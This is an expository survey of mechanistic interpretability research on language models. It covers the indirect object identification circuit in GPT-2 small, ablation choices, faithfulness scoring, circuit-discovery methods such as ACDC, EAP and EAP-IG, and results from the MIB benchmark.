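# How well interpreting selected parts of a neural network predicts its behaviour on other inputs

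## What does it mean for part of a network to explain its behaviour?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, called weights, which an automatic training process adjusts. Reading the weights reveals very little about why the network gives one output rather than another. Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain the outputs. One part of it, mechanistic interpretability, involves looking inside the network for the steps that lead from input to output.

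Whole networks are too large to analyse at once, so researchers pick one behaviour, collect some inputs that produce it, and look for a small number of internal parts that seem responsible. They then tend to state the result in general terms, as an account of how the model adds numbers or picks a name. But their evidence comes from the inputs they used, and other inputs may give a different result.

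How much this matters depends on what an explanation is for. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach other practical goals such as controlling it. An explanation that fits only the examples it came from gives little help in predicting the network's behaviour on other inputs.

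### Components, edges and circuits

Most of the evidence concerns language models that use a design called the transformer. These models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and compute a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. A token with a higher logit has a higher probability.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) sets out a description of transformers that much later work relies on. Each token position has its own list of numbers, called the residual stream, which begins as an encoding of the token. Each layer in turn reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original encoding and everything the earlier layers have added. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel between layers because it does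 no processing of its own.

Attention layers move information between positions. Each contains several attention heads that work in parallel, and a head reads from the stream of one token and writes to the stream of another. Separate weights determine which token it reads from and what information it moves. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on each position by itself. Each neuron in these layers computes a single number, its activation, and adds to the stream in proportion to that number.

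A component is any part of a network that a researcher can single out, such as a neuron, an attention head, an MLP layer, a weight or a connection. An edge is a connection that carries one component's output to another's input. Each head or MLP layer feeds all the later ones through the shared stream, so the number of edges grows quickly. *MechRL* (2026) reports roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, which is tiny by current standards.

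A circuit is a subset of components and edges that someone proposes as responsible for a particular behaviour. Finding such a subset only gives a researcher something to test. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that words such as "circuit" and "mechanism" stand for different measured quantities in different papers, which makes results hard to compare.

### A running example: John and Mary

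*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes one of the most studied circuits in any language model. The researchers tested GPT-2 small on prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the sensible next word is "Mary". The task is called indirect object identification (IOI) because the person who receives the drink is the indirect object.

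Wang and colleagues produced their prompts from 15 sentence templates, filling in random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small scored the receiver above the giver 99.3% of the time. The average gap between the two names' logits (the logit difference) was 3.56, and a gap of that size means odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name.

A person could solve the task in three steps:

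1. Find all the names in the sentence (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard the name that occurs twice (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

Wang and colleagues claim that the model does much the same, with particular attention heads carrying out each step. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first one and write a signal that this name has appeared before. S-inhibition heads (S for subject, meaning John) move that signal to the end of the prompt, where it makes the name mover heads attend less to John. Name mover heads copy whichever name they attend to, which is then mostly Mary. To test the copying directly, Wang and colleagues simulated what each name mover head would write if it attended perfectly to a given name. That name was among the top five predicted tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

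The circuit has 26 attention heads in seven groups. The paper gives its size as 1.1%, but that counts each head separately at every token position; 26 of the model's 144 heads is about 18%. "The IOI circuit" also refers only to a selection of attention heads. The researchers left all the MLP layers running, and the model could no longer do the task if they switched off every MLP layer after the first.

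The 26 heads also don't all favour the right name. Negative name mover heads lower its score, and backup name mover heads do little of the copying unless the regular name movers fail. When the researchers switched off all the regular name movers together, the backups took over and the logit difference fell by only 5%.

### Switching off everything else

To find out whether a circuit can perform the task, a researcher has to run it without the rest of the model. A list of edges cannot be run by itself, as Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues explain in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024). When an edge is removed, the component at its far end still needs an input. Ablation means replacing a component's signal with a stand-in value, and there are three common choices.

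Zero ablation, the simplest option, replaces a component's output with zeros. But zero is an arbitrary value. Later components may depend on the output's usual level even when its variation is irrelevant to the task, and Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results.

Mean ablation replaces a component's value with its average over a reference set of inputs. For IOI, the reference prompts used the same templates with three unrelated names, so that no name occurred twice. Ordinary IOI prompts all contain a repeated name, so an average over them would still carry the information that a name is repeated, which is half the solution.

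Resampling ablation replaces a component's value with the value it has on one other input. Shi and colleagues give the example of the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19", which the model should continue with a number above 73. They run the model a second time with 1901 in place of 1973 and store every activation. Then they run the circuit on the original prompt and use the stored values wherever an edge is missing. Everything outside the circuit still reflects a sentence about a war and its dates, but not the need for a number above 73.

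Mean and resampling ablation delete the information that varies across the reference inputs and keep the information that stays constant, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) explains. In IOI, they remove the identity of the names but keep the grammar. This is useful because the IOI circuit isn't meant to include everything the model needs to write English. It also means that the reference inputs partly define the task. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, notes that if the stand-in prompt swaps one name for a random name, the circuit has to favour the right name over a random one rather than produce the right name outright.

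Researchers can also choose whether to ablate a head's whole output, which changes the input to every later component, or a single edge, which changes the input to only one of them. Such choices can change the measured result considerably even when the circuit stays the same.

### Scoring the match

Faithfulness is how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's output when everything outside it is ablated. Mueller and colleagues use a normalised version, which has become common:

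$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\text{empty})}{m(\text{full}) - m(\text{empty})}$$

Here $m$ is a measure of the output, usually the average logit difference over a set of prompts. Its value is $m(\text{full})$ for the untouched model, $m(C)$ when only the circuit is intact, and $m(\text{empty})$ when every component is ablated. Subtracting $m(\text{empty})$ avoids crediting the circuit with what the model outputs even when every component is ablated.

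Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4.0 and the empty circuit has one of 0.5, a gap of 3.5. A circuit that reaches 3.3 recovers 2.8 of that gap, so $f = 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8$. A score of 1 means that the circuit has the same average logit difference as the full model, and 0 means that it does no better than ablating everything.

$f$ can go beyond either value. The negative name mover heads lower the full model's logit difference, so a circuit that leaves them out might reach 4.7, which gives $f = 4.2 / 3.5 = 1.2$. This circuit does the task better than the model it should explain, but its logit difference is as far from the model's as that of the circuit that scored 0.8.

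A score falls below 0 when the circuit does worse than no circuit at all. If the remaining parts push towards the wrong answer, and the parts that would have corrected them are gone, the logit difference could drop to 0.15, giving $f = -0.35 / 3.5 = -0.1$. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) found a circuit for addition in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that scored −0.17 on an unrelated task, recalling which object was in which box.

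Some researchers do not subtract the empty-circuit value. Wang and colleagues report that the IOI circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance, meaning that its logit difference is 0.46 below the full model's 3.56. Percentages calculated with different formulas are not directly comparable.

### Three things that might carry over

A researcher who has found a circuit on one set of prompts could make at least three different claims about another set, and papers do not always make clear which one they tested.

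The most modest claim is that the same components matter on new prompts. Researchers check this by repeating the search on those prompts and comparing the two lists of components. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that a model that handles a new prompt format might be using the same components in the same way, the same components in a different way, or other components altogether. Comparing the lists can show whether the components have changed, but not whether the same components are being used differently.

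It also leaves open whether the shared components have much effect on the model's behaviour. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits made of whole heads and layers recurred strongly across inputs on a Boolean logic task, yet they had low necessity, meaning the model could largely do without them. Circuits made of single neurons recurred far less and often mattered more. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a similar earlier finding that moderate overlap between two circuits does not predict how faithful they are.

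A stronger claim is that the isolated circuit gives the same outputs as the full model on the new prompts. Testing this requires running the circuit on those prompts with everything else ablated and computing its faithfulness. This test is more informative than a comparison of lists because it measures behaviour, but matching outputs can come from different computations. A match on a single prompt is very weak evidence. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes a ten-edge circuit that happens to match the model on the one input under study, although its overall behaviour is far from the model's.

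Larger samples make such coincidences unlikely but do not remove the problem. Wang and colleagues describe an imaginary model with two identical circuits running side by side, either of which can produce the answer alone. A researcher who finds only one of them would measure perfect faithfulness despite missing half the mechanism, and would wrongly expect the model to fail if that circuit broke. The backup name mover heads show that real models can contain something similar.

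Another claim is that a human-readable account predicts the outputs. For IOI, the account is the three-step recipe, which anyone can apply to a new sentence to predict which name GPT-2 will give, without running any part of the model. The account is separate from the circuit, and either can succeed where the other fails. A circuit might reproduce the model's outputs on new prompts while the recipe gets them wrong, because the heads do something subtler than the recipe describes. The recipe might also keep predicting correctly even when quite different heads produce the outputs.

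*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) goes further and reserves the term "explanatory faithfulness" for accounts that match the model's internal steps as well as its outputs. Even this match is relative to a set of inputs and may be approximate. An account only needs to get the outputs right to predict behaviour, but one that also gets the steps right is more likely to predict correctly on untested inputs.

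### Which new inputs?

"Other inputs" can be held-out or shifted. Held-out inputs are new examples from the same distribution as those used to select the components. For IOI, that means the same 15 templates with new random names. Shifted inputs differ systematically, for instance in wording or subject. Rai and colleagues tested both. For each version of a task, they used 600 prompts to find a circuit and another 200 of the same kind to score it. They also wrote versions of IOI with three people instead of two, passive sentences, or single letters instead of names, and ran circuits from one version on another.

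Testing on held-out inputs can reveal whether the selected parts only fit quirks of particular examples, but not whether they depend on something all the examples share. In every standard IOI prompt, the giver's name occurs twice and the receiver's name once, so testing on more prompts from the same templates won't show what the circuit does when that changes.

Some tests fall between the two. Mueller and colleagues keep a private IOI test set whose sentences have the same form as the public ones but deliberately use names and objects that don't appear in the public data. This makes the test a little harder than ordinary held-out prompts and much easier than a change of grammar.

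### Reading activations instead of running the subset

Researchers can also get predictions from part of a network by training a probe, a simple classifier that takes the activations of chosen neurons or other components as input. For IOI, one could record the outputs of the S-inhibition heads on thousands of prompts and train a probe to predict from them which name occurs twice. The model runs as usual, with nothing ablated.

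Running a circuit alone and training a probe test different things. The circuit uses the network's own weights, so a good match with the full network's output shows that the circuit's components are enough to produce the behaviour under the chosen ablation. A probe has its own weights, fitted to labelled examples, and its success shows that the activations contain information about the labels. Sharkey and colleagues stress that this does not show that the network uses the information, since a probe can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the output.

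A probe used only for forecasting doesn't need to detect a cause of the behaviour, just as a barometer helps to predict storms without causing them. But activations contain so many numbers that some will correlate with almost any label, by chance or because of a regularity in the training examples. Sharkey and colleagues therefore advise testing probes on inputs that differ from those examples in relevant ways.

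### What counts as a successful prediction

Sharkey and colleagues treat every description of a component's role as a hypothesis, to be tested by whether it makes good predictions about the network. They insist on this because the field has repeatedly produced convincing interpretations that later turned out to be false. It is easy to find a plausible explanation for behaviour already observed, but testing its predictions on inputs that weren't used to form it can show that it is wrong.

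Accuracy alone is a poor measure of success, however. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which is about the explanations that language models give of their own answers, suggests instead measuring how much better an observer predicts what the model will do on a related input with the explanation than without it.

For IOI, an observer who knows only that GPT-2 small is good at the task can always predict that it will give the right name, and will be correct on 99.3% of ordinary prompts. The three-step recipe makes the same prediction, so it adds almost nothing on those prompts, however many a researcher tries. The useful tests are prompts where the recipe implies something that the model's general competence does not. On prompts that repeat both names, for example, the recipe discards both and has no name left to output, but Nainani and colleagues found that the model still usually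 gives the right one.

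## How are components selected, and how are selection methods compared?

Any subset of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges could in principle be the circuit for a task. There are too many subsets to test them all, so every selection method takes a shortcut. The methods differ in how many model runs they need and in what they assume about how components work together, and they often return different circuits for the same task.

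Nearly all selection methods start from pairs of prompts. The clean prompt produces the behaviour, and the corrupted prompt resembles it but calls for a different answer. In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, for example, a clean prompt might be "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) changes the second "John" to a third name, such as "Sally", so the model has no reason to prefer "Mary" to "John".

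### Patching one edge at a time

The most direct method is activation patching. A researcher runs the model on the clean prompt, replaces the signal on one edge with its value on the corrupted prompt, and records how much the logit difference changes. If the change exceeds a threshold, the researcher adds the edge to the circuit. This is resampling ablation applied to a single edge instead of to everything outside a circuit. In early circuit studies, researchers did much of this by hand, following up the large effects and then working out what each component did.

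Exact edge patching takes a separate run for each edge on each prompt, so 100 prompts on GPT-2 small take more than 3 million runs. Larger models have more edges, and each run takes more compute. Mueller and colleagues could run exact edge patching only on their two smallest models, and even there they used fewer examples than for other methods.

The scores are exact, but each one measures the effect of ablating a single edge while leaving the others intact. Testing a circuit means ablating thousands of edges at once. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with an analogy from Judea Pearl. Two soldiers fire at a prisoner, and either shot alone would kill him. Stopping one soldier doesn't save the prisoner, so testing them separately suggests that neither shot matters. Ablating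 GPT-2's name mover heads causes the same problem, because its backup name mover heads can take over.

Edin and colleagues show that it can also happen inside a single attention head. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between two tokens that carry the same information. Attention weights sum to one, so suppressing one token moves its share to the other, and the head's output stays the same. The output changes only if both tokens are suppressed.

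### ACDC

Conmy and colleagues automated the search in 2023 with an algorithm named ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery). It prunes the whole graph greedily:

1. Start with every edge in place.
2. Replace one edge's signal with its corrupted value and run the model.
3. If the output barely changes, leave that edge out for good. Otherwise put it back.
4. Move on to the next edge.

ACDC keeps earlier removals in place, so it handles redundancy better than patching from the full model each time. If two edges duplicate each other, removing one changes nothing, but the other then becomes necessary and stays in the circuit. Hanna and colleagues accept that scoring each edge independently may be less accurate for this kind of search.

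The resulting circuit still contains only one of the duplicates, and which one depends on the order in which the algorithm visits them. A greedy search also never reverses a removal, even if it later turns out to be a mistake. The search still needs at least one run per edge, and the runs must be done in sequence because each depends on the decisions before it.

### Edge attribution patching

Edge attribution patching (EAP), which grew out of a 2023 proposal by Neel Nanda, estimates the result of every patch without performing any of them. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, the attribution score is

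$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \nabla_v L(s)$$

Here $s$ is the clean prompt, $z_u$ is the output of $u$ on that prompt, and $z'_u$ is its output on the corrupted one. $L$ is the loss, which is the logit difference with its sign reversed. The gradient $\nabla_v L(s)$ measures how steeply the loss changes when the input to $v$ changes slightly. The formula multiplies the difference between the two outputs by this slope. It is a first-order estimate because it ignores any change in the slope between the two outputs.

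For each pair of prompts, EAP runs one forward pass on the corrupted prompt, and one forward and one backward pass on the clean prompt. The backward pass computes the gradients for all components at once, so EAP needs three passes instead of tens of thousands.

EAP can underestimate an edge's effect because it measures the slope at a single point. Suppose the loss is constant while an activation is between 8 and 10, and rises by 1 for each unit the activation falls below 8. The activation is 10 on the clean prompt and 2 on the corrupted one, so patching it would raise the loss by 6. But the slope at 10 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of 0.

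EAP can also overestimate an effect. Inside an attention head, the model multiplies a query by a key, and both depend on the same input. In an example from Edin and colleagues, the input is 3 and the weights are 4 and 5, so the query is 12, the key is 15 and their product is 180. Setting the input to zero would lower the product by 180, but EAP estimates a drop of 360 because the gradient counts the effect once through the query and again through the key.

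### Averaging the slope: EAP-IG

Hanna and colleagues proposed EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which measures the slope at several points between the corrupted and clean prompts and takes the average:

$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(s' + \tfrac{k}{m}(s - s')\right)$$

In this formula, $s$ and $s'$ are the numerical encodings of the two prompts, because one can't interpolate between two sentences as text. With $m = 1$, the only interpolation point is the clean prompt, and the formula reduces to EAP.

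In the example above, suppose the activation changes evenly as the prompts blend. At the five steps, it is 3.6, 5.2, 6.8, 8.4 and 10. The slope is −1 at the first three values and 0 at the other two, so the average slope is −0.6. Multiplying this by the change of −8 gives 4.8, which is much closer to the true value of 6.

With five steps, EAP-IG takes five times as long as EAP but is still much faster than patching. Hanna and colleagues found that using any number of steps above two gave similar circuits. Another version, from Marks and colleagues, blends a component's activations instead of the prompts. It works through the model layer by layer, so its running time also grows with the model's depth.

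Averaging also lets researchers score edges by KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. EAP cannot do this because the unpatched model's divergence from itself is zero and the slope there is also zero, so every edge scores zero.

On six tasks with GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's. The difference was large for subject-verb agreement, where the model has to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is". EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. Unlike other methods, EAP did not give a high score to the edge from the token encodings into the first MLP layer, an edge the task depends on. But on IOI, the faithfulness of both EAP and EAP-IG circuits levelled off at about 0.6 when the methods used the logit difference, while circuits from exact patching soon passed 0.8.

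Later methods alter the backward pass. GIM (Gradient Interaction Modifications), from Edin and colleagues, flattens the attention weights when it computes gradients so that duplicate tokens no longer hide each other's influence. It also halves gradients at multiplications to stop double counting, and treats normalisation steps as constants.

### Learned masks

A researcher can train the selection as a whole instead of scoring edges separately. Each edge gets an adjustable mask value, and edges with lower values are ablated more often or more fully. Gradient descent adjusts all the values together, with one penalty for departing from the full model's output and another for keeping too many edges. After training, the researcher keeps the edges whose values are above a cut-off and drops the rest.

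Training a mask over edges accounts for interactions between them, but it takes a lot of memory and a separate training run for each behaviour. Mueller and colleagues tested one such method, uniform gradient sampling (UGS), and could not fit it to their larger models. The cut-off also introduces error, because training tunes partly present edges while the final circuit contains only whole ones. A mask has thousands of adjustable values, so it can overfit when there are few examples.

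To avoid repeating the search for every behaviour, *MechRL* uses reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward) to train a policy that removes edges from GPT-2 small while keeping the output close to the original. After training on twelve behaviours, the frozen policy searched for circuits for seven others. It found a 628-edge circuit for gendered pronouns with a faithfulness of 0.997, and a 1,175-edge circuit for a simple syllogism with a faithfulness of 0.826. These scores use KL divergence, so they are not comparable with scores based on logit differences. The search procedure transfers to new behaviours, but each behaviour still gets its own circuit. The policy only chooses among the 3,000 edges that EAP-IG ranks highest, and it doesn't match a separate search for each behaviour on circuit size or computation.

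### From scores to a circuit

An attribution score is computed for one pair of prompts. To find a circuit for a whole task, researchers average each component's score over many pairs, then keep the components with the highest averages. For example, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) averaged scores over 300 training pairs and evaluated the selected components on 40 held-out pairs.

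Averaging scores across prompts can hide important edges. An edge that scores +2 on half the prompts and −2 on the other half averages zero, so it is left out of the circuit even though it affects the output on every prompt. An edge that scores 20 on one prompt in a hundred and zero on the rest averages 0.2, so it ranks below one that scores 0.3 on every prompt. A circuit chosen by average score therefore reflects typical prompts and may leave out edges that matter for unusual ones.

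Such sign changes happen in practice. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a method by Nikankin and colleagues to address them, which recomputes the average scores on many random resamples of the training examples and discards edges whose sign is unstable. This removes noise, but it could also remove an edge that consistently helps on one kind of prompt and hurts on another.

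Researchers also have to decide whether to rank components by the signed or absolute value of their scores. Ranking by signed value leaves out components with negative scores, such as the negative name mover heads.

Simply taking the strongest edges can leave dead ends, such as a connection into a head whose output connects to nothing else in the circuit. Hanna and colleagues avoid this by building the circuit backwards from the model's output. At each step they add the strongest edge that leads into something already in the circuit.

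### Why overlap is a poor test

Early comparisons judged an automatic method by how much of a manually found circuit it recovered, and EAP did well by that standard. But Hanna and colleagues found that the smallest EAP circuit containing at least 90% of the components in the manual IOI circuit had a faithfulness of 0%. The equivalent circuit for completing a war's end date reached 51%.

Overlap with the manual circuit counts every component equally, so a circuit can score well and still fail because it lacks one essential connection. The manual circuit may also be wrong or incomplete, in which case a better method would score lower for departing from it.

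Hanna and colleagues found the same problem when they ran circuits from one task on another. Over all pairs of tasks, the overlap in components correlated strongly with faithfulness (0.86), largely because circuits usually failed on the other task when overlap was very low and worked when it was very high. Intermediate overlap predicted faithfulness less well. For example, the circuits for naming a capital's country and for naming a word's category ("diamonds, and other gems") had an overlap of 0.58. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, but the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on categories. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it couldn't have predicted both results.

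### Two measures of a whole method

Faithfulness scores one circuit of one size, and a method that wins at 500 edges may lose at 2,000. Mueller and colleagues therefore designed the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) to score a method over a range of sizes. If $C_k$ is the circuit that a method produces when it may keep a proportion $k$ of the edges, the two measures are

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

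CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. Higher is better, and circuits that outperform the full model raise the score further. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between that curve and the line $f = 1$. Lower is better, and faithfulness above 1 counts against a method just as faithfulness below 1 does. CPR is suited to finding the parts that help with a task, while CMD is suited to explaining what the model does, including its mistakes.

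The two can disagree. Suppose two methods have these faithfulness scores:

| Proportion of edges kept | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Method B | 0 | 1.4 | 1 |

The benchmark approximates each area with trapezoids, multiplying the average of each pair of neighbouring values by the width of the interval between them. For CPR, method A gets 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.65 and method B gets 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.95, so B scores better. For CMD, where lower is better, A's distances from 1 are 1, 0.2 and 0, which give 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.35. B's are 1, 0.4 and 0, which give 0.35 + 0.10 = 0.45, so A scores better.

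The CMD result depends on how widely spaced the measured sizes are. When straight lines join the measured points, B's curve crosses 1 between the first two sizes, and the exact area between the curve and 1 is only 0.31, which would put B ahead. The benchmark uses ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, but none between 50% and 100%.

That spacing also means that circuits with fewer than 5% of the edges account for only a twentieth of the area, although Hanna and colleagues were aiming for circuits with 1–2% because small ones are easier to study. A method whose circuits recovered nothing up to 2% of the edges and everything from 5% upwards would still have a CMD of about 0.03, an excellent score on this benchmark. Both measures also have the weaknesses of faithfulness, which can rank a worse circuit above a better one.

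### What the benchmark found

MIB covers four kinds of task: IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B, which has 8 billion weights. These are some of the CMD scores that Mueller and colleagues report, with lower scores better:

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Colour questions, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | IOI, Llama-3.1 8B | Harder science questions, Llama-3.1 8B |
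|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, blending prompts | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.37 |
| Learned mask (UGS) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | – | – |

Mueller and colleagues rank EAP-IG with blended prompts first overall, across all tasks and both measures. They find plain EAP, UGS and the other version of EAP-IG competitive. The order varies across the columns of their results table, and on the harder science questions plain EAP beats both versions of EAP-IG.

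A method whose circuits recovered nothing with up to half the edges would have a CMD of 0.75, so the random circuits seem to do almost nothing even when they contain half the model. The random row averages three draws, so it is a sanity check rather than a statistical test of any one circuit against chance. Information flow routes fails this check on IOI in Llama, with a CMD of 0.83. This method keeps an edge when one component's output resembles the next one's input, and it never intervenes on the model.

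Exact patching did surprisingly badly on Qwen, given that EAP and EAP-IG only approximate it. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it may have had too few examples, and that effects measured one edge at a time may not predict what happens when many edges are removed together. UGS considers edges together, but it lagged on the colour questions. It may have overfitted, since that task has only 110 training prompts, compared with 10,000 for IOI.

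The benchmark also favours methods that select edges with the same ablation it uses for scoring. On IOI in GPT-2 small, EAP scored 0.03 (lower is better) when it used corrupted prompts, as the benchmark does, and 0.29 when it used averages. The circuits found with averages might have scored better if the benchmark had used averages too.

In one comparison, the correct edges were known because Mueller and colleagues had trained a small model to implement a specific IOI circuit. They measured how well each method ranked those edges above the others, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. EAP-IG with blended activations scored highest, at 0.81. EAP scored 0.78 with averages and 0.73 with corrupted prompts, although the version with corrupted prompts had done better on CMD. Exact patching scored 0.28, below the random ranking's 0.44. One artificial model is limited evidence, but it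 shows that a method can do better than another on CMD and still be worse at identifying the true edges.

### The 2025 shared task

BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, ran an open competition on MIB in 2025. Arad and colleagues report that three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits, and that most of the gains were in CPR. A method by Mondorf and colleagues averages the scores of EAP, both versions of EAP-IG and a learned mask that starts from EAP-IG's scores. On IOI in GPT-2 small, this method reached a CPR of 2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG with blended prompts. Both had a CMD of 0.03.

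A CPR of 2.43 means that, averaged over circuit sizes, the circuits' preference for the right name is more than twice the full model's. Such circuits may help find the components that favour this name, but they do not reproduce the full model's behaviour.

Nikankin and colleagues' method, which filters out edges with unstable signs, matched or slightly improved on the best earlier CMD scores in several settings. But it did worse than plain EAP on the colour questions in Llama, with a CMD of 0.45 compared with 0.09. Brunello and colleagues' method, which scores whole paths from input to output instead of single edges, had a CMD of 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 small but 0.57 on the same task in Qwen. The ranking of methods on one model therefore only weakly predicts their ranking on another.

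The two measures also rank methods differently in practice. In the competition's results, a version of integrated gradients that scores whole components rather than edges had the highest CPR on the colour questions in Llama, 1.87 against 1.00 for EAP. In the original MIB results, Mueller and colleagues report that its CMD on the same task was 0.33, far worse than EAP's 0.09. The benchmark builds separate circuits for each measure, ranking edges by absolute score for CMD, so a method's CPR and CMD come from different circuits.

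### Circuits made of neurons

The circuits in MIB consist mostly of attention heads and whole MLP layers. A single MLP layer in Llama-3.1 8B contains thousands of neurons, and Arora and colleagues looked for smaller units in that model. Many researchers had assumed that single neurons would not work as units and had instead used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to re-express a model's activations as a larger set of mostly inactive features.

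Arora and colleagues ranked neurons with RelP (relevance patching). Like GIM, RelP changes the gradient computation by replacing nonlinear steps with linear approximations. It needs only one backward pass, compared with ten for their version of integrated gradients. On subject-verb agreement, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness, roughly as good as autoencoder features. A neuron at two token positions counts as two neurons in this total.

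They also measured completeness by ablating the circuit and leaving the rest of the model running. If the circuit contains everything relevant, the model should then do no better than with all the units ablated. The 200 neurons nearly met this standard too, which makes it less likely that the search missed other neurons that do the same job. However, it took about 100,000 edges between neurons to exceed 80% faithfulness, far too many for a person to read.

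In a separate case study, the researchers traced a circuit for one question, which asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They then tested 50 questions of the same form, changing the activation of a neuron that seemed to help the model name a capital. On most of these questions, this switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state. A neuron can thus play the same role on many questions that share a template.

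RelP's scores on MIB come from a different experiment, which used attention heads and MLP layers instead of neurons. Its CMD in Llama averaged 0.08 over five tasks. Random edges averaged 0.74, a figure Arora and colleagues took from the original MIB results. RelP led or tied on three of the five tasks, and they describe it as the best attribution method on the benchmark, but plain EAP also averaged 0.08.

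### Ranking neurons by agreement

Another line of research ranks neurons by how well they reveal a property of the input, such as whether a word is a verb. Because there is no circuit to run and no list of correct neurons to compare with, Fan, Dalvi and colleagues suggested in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (2023) that a ranking should score well if other methods pick the same neurons.

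One method, Probeless, ranks neurons by comparing their average activation on words that have a property with their average on words that lack it, which requires no training. Lasso trains a linear probe with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, then ranks neurons by the weights that remain. Linguistic Correlation Analysis (LCA) adds a second penalty that encourages the probe to spread weight across similar neurons. The baseline is a random ranking.

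A simple measure of agreement is the share of the top $n$ neurons that two rankings have in common. In a layer of 768 neurons, a random top ten shares on average 1.3% of its members with any other top ten. Higher overlap shows that two methods respond to something other than chance, but that may not be the property the researcher cares about. If every past-tense sentence in the data contains "yesterday", all the methods could agree on neurons that detect that word. Lasso and LCA are both linear probes with similar penalties, so they will tend to agree whether or not they are right, and a method that found the correct neurons in a different way would score badly on agreement with them.

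Hanna and colleagues ran into a similar problem with edges. EAP's ranking of all edges was closer to exact patching's than EAP-IG's was, yet EAP-IG produced more faithful circuits. Most edges hardly matter, so agreeing with patching about their order makes little difference. EAP-IG agreed better with patching on roughly the top 50 edges, which had much more influence on the result.

### Do these comparisons use shifted inputs?

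Almost no comparisons of selection methods test the selected components on a different kind of input from the one used to select them. The biggest change MIB makes is to use new names and objects in its private IOI test, which the shared task also used. The 40 held-out pairs in the neuron experiments follow the same templates as the 300 training pairs.

A side experiment by Hanna and colleagues comes closest to a test on shifted prompts. They ran a circuit for completing year ranges on price ranges ("The ring's price ranges from $1741 to $17") and on bare sequences of rising numbers. They also ran the circuits for those two tasks on each other's prompts and on the year-range prompts. Faithfulness stayed high in every case. But they used one circuit per task, chosen because it was at least 85% faithful on that task. They did not compare selection methods on the shifted prompts, so EAP-IG's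 advantage over EAP might grow, shrink or disappear when the wording changes.

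## Can the usual score prefer the worse subset?

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* that, of two circuits of equal size, the one that reproduces the model's answers less well sometimes gets the higher faithfulness score. Researchers usually treat the higher-scoring circuit as the better one, which is only safe if the score depends mainly on the circuit. Miller and colleagues showed in 2024 that it also depends heavily on how the researcher carries out the ablation.

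### Six choices in an ablation experiment

Miller and colleagues list six ways in which ablation experiments vary:

- the size of the units, from whole layers down to single neurons
- whether to replace a component's whole output, a single edge, or a complete path from input to output
- the replacement value, such as zero, an average or a resampled activation
- whether to ablate at every token position or only at particular ones
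- whether to run the clean prompt and remove its signal, or run the corrupted prompt and put the clean signal back
- whether to ablate the circuit or everything outside it

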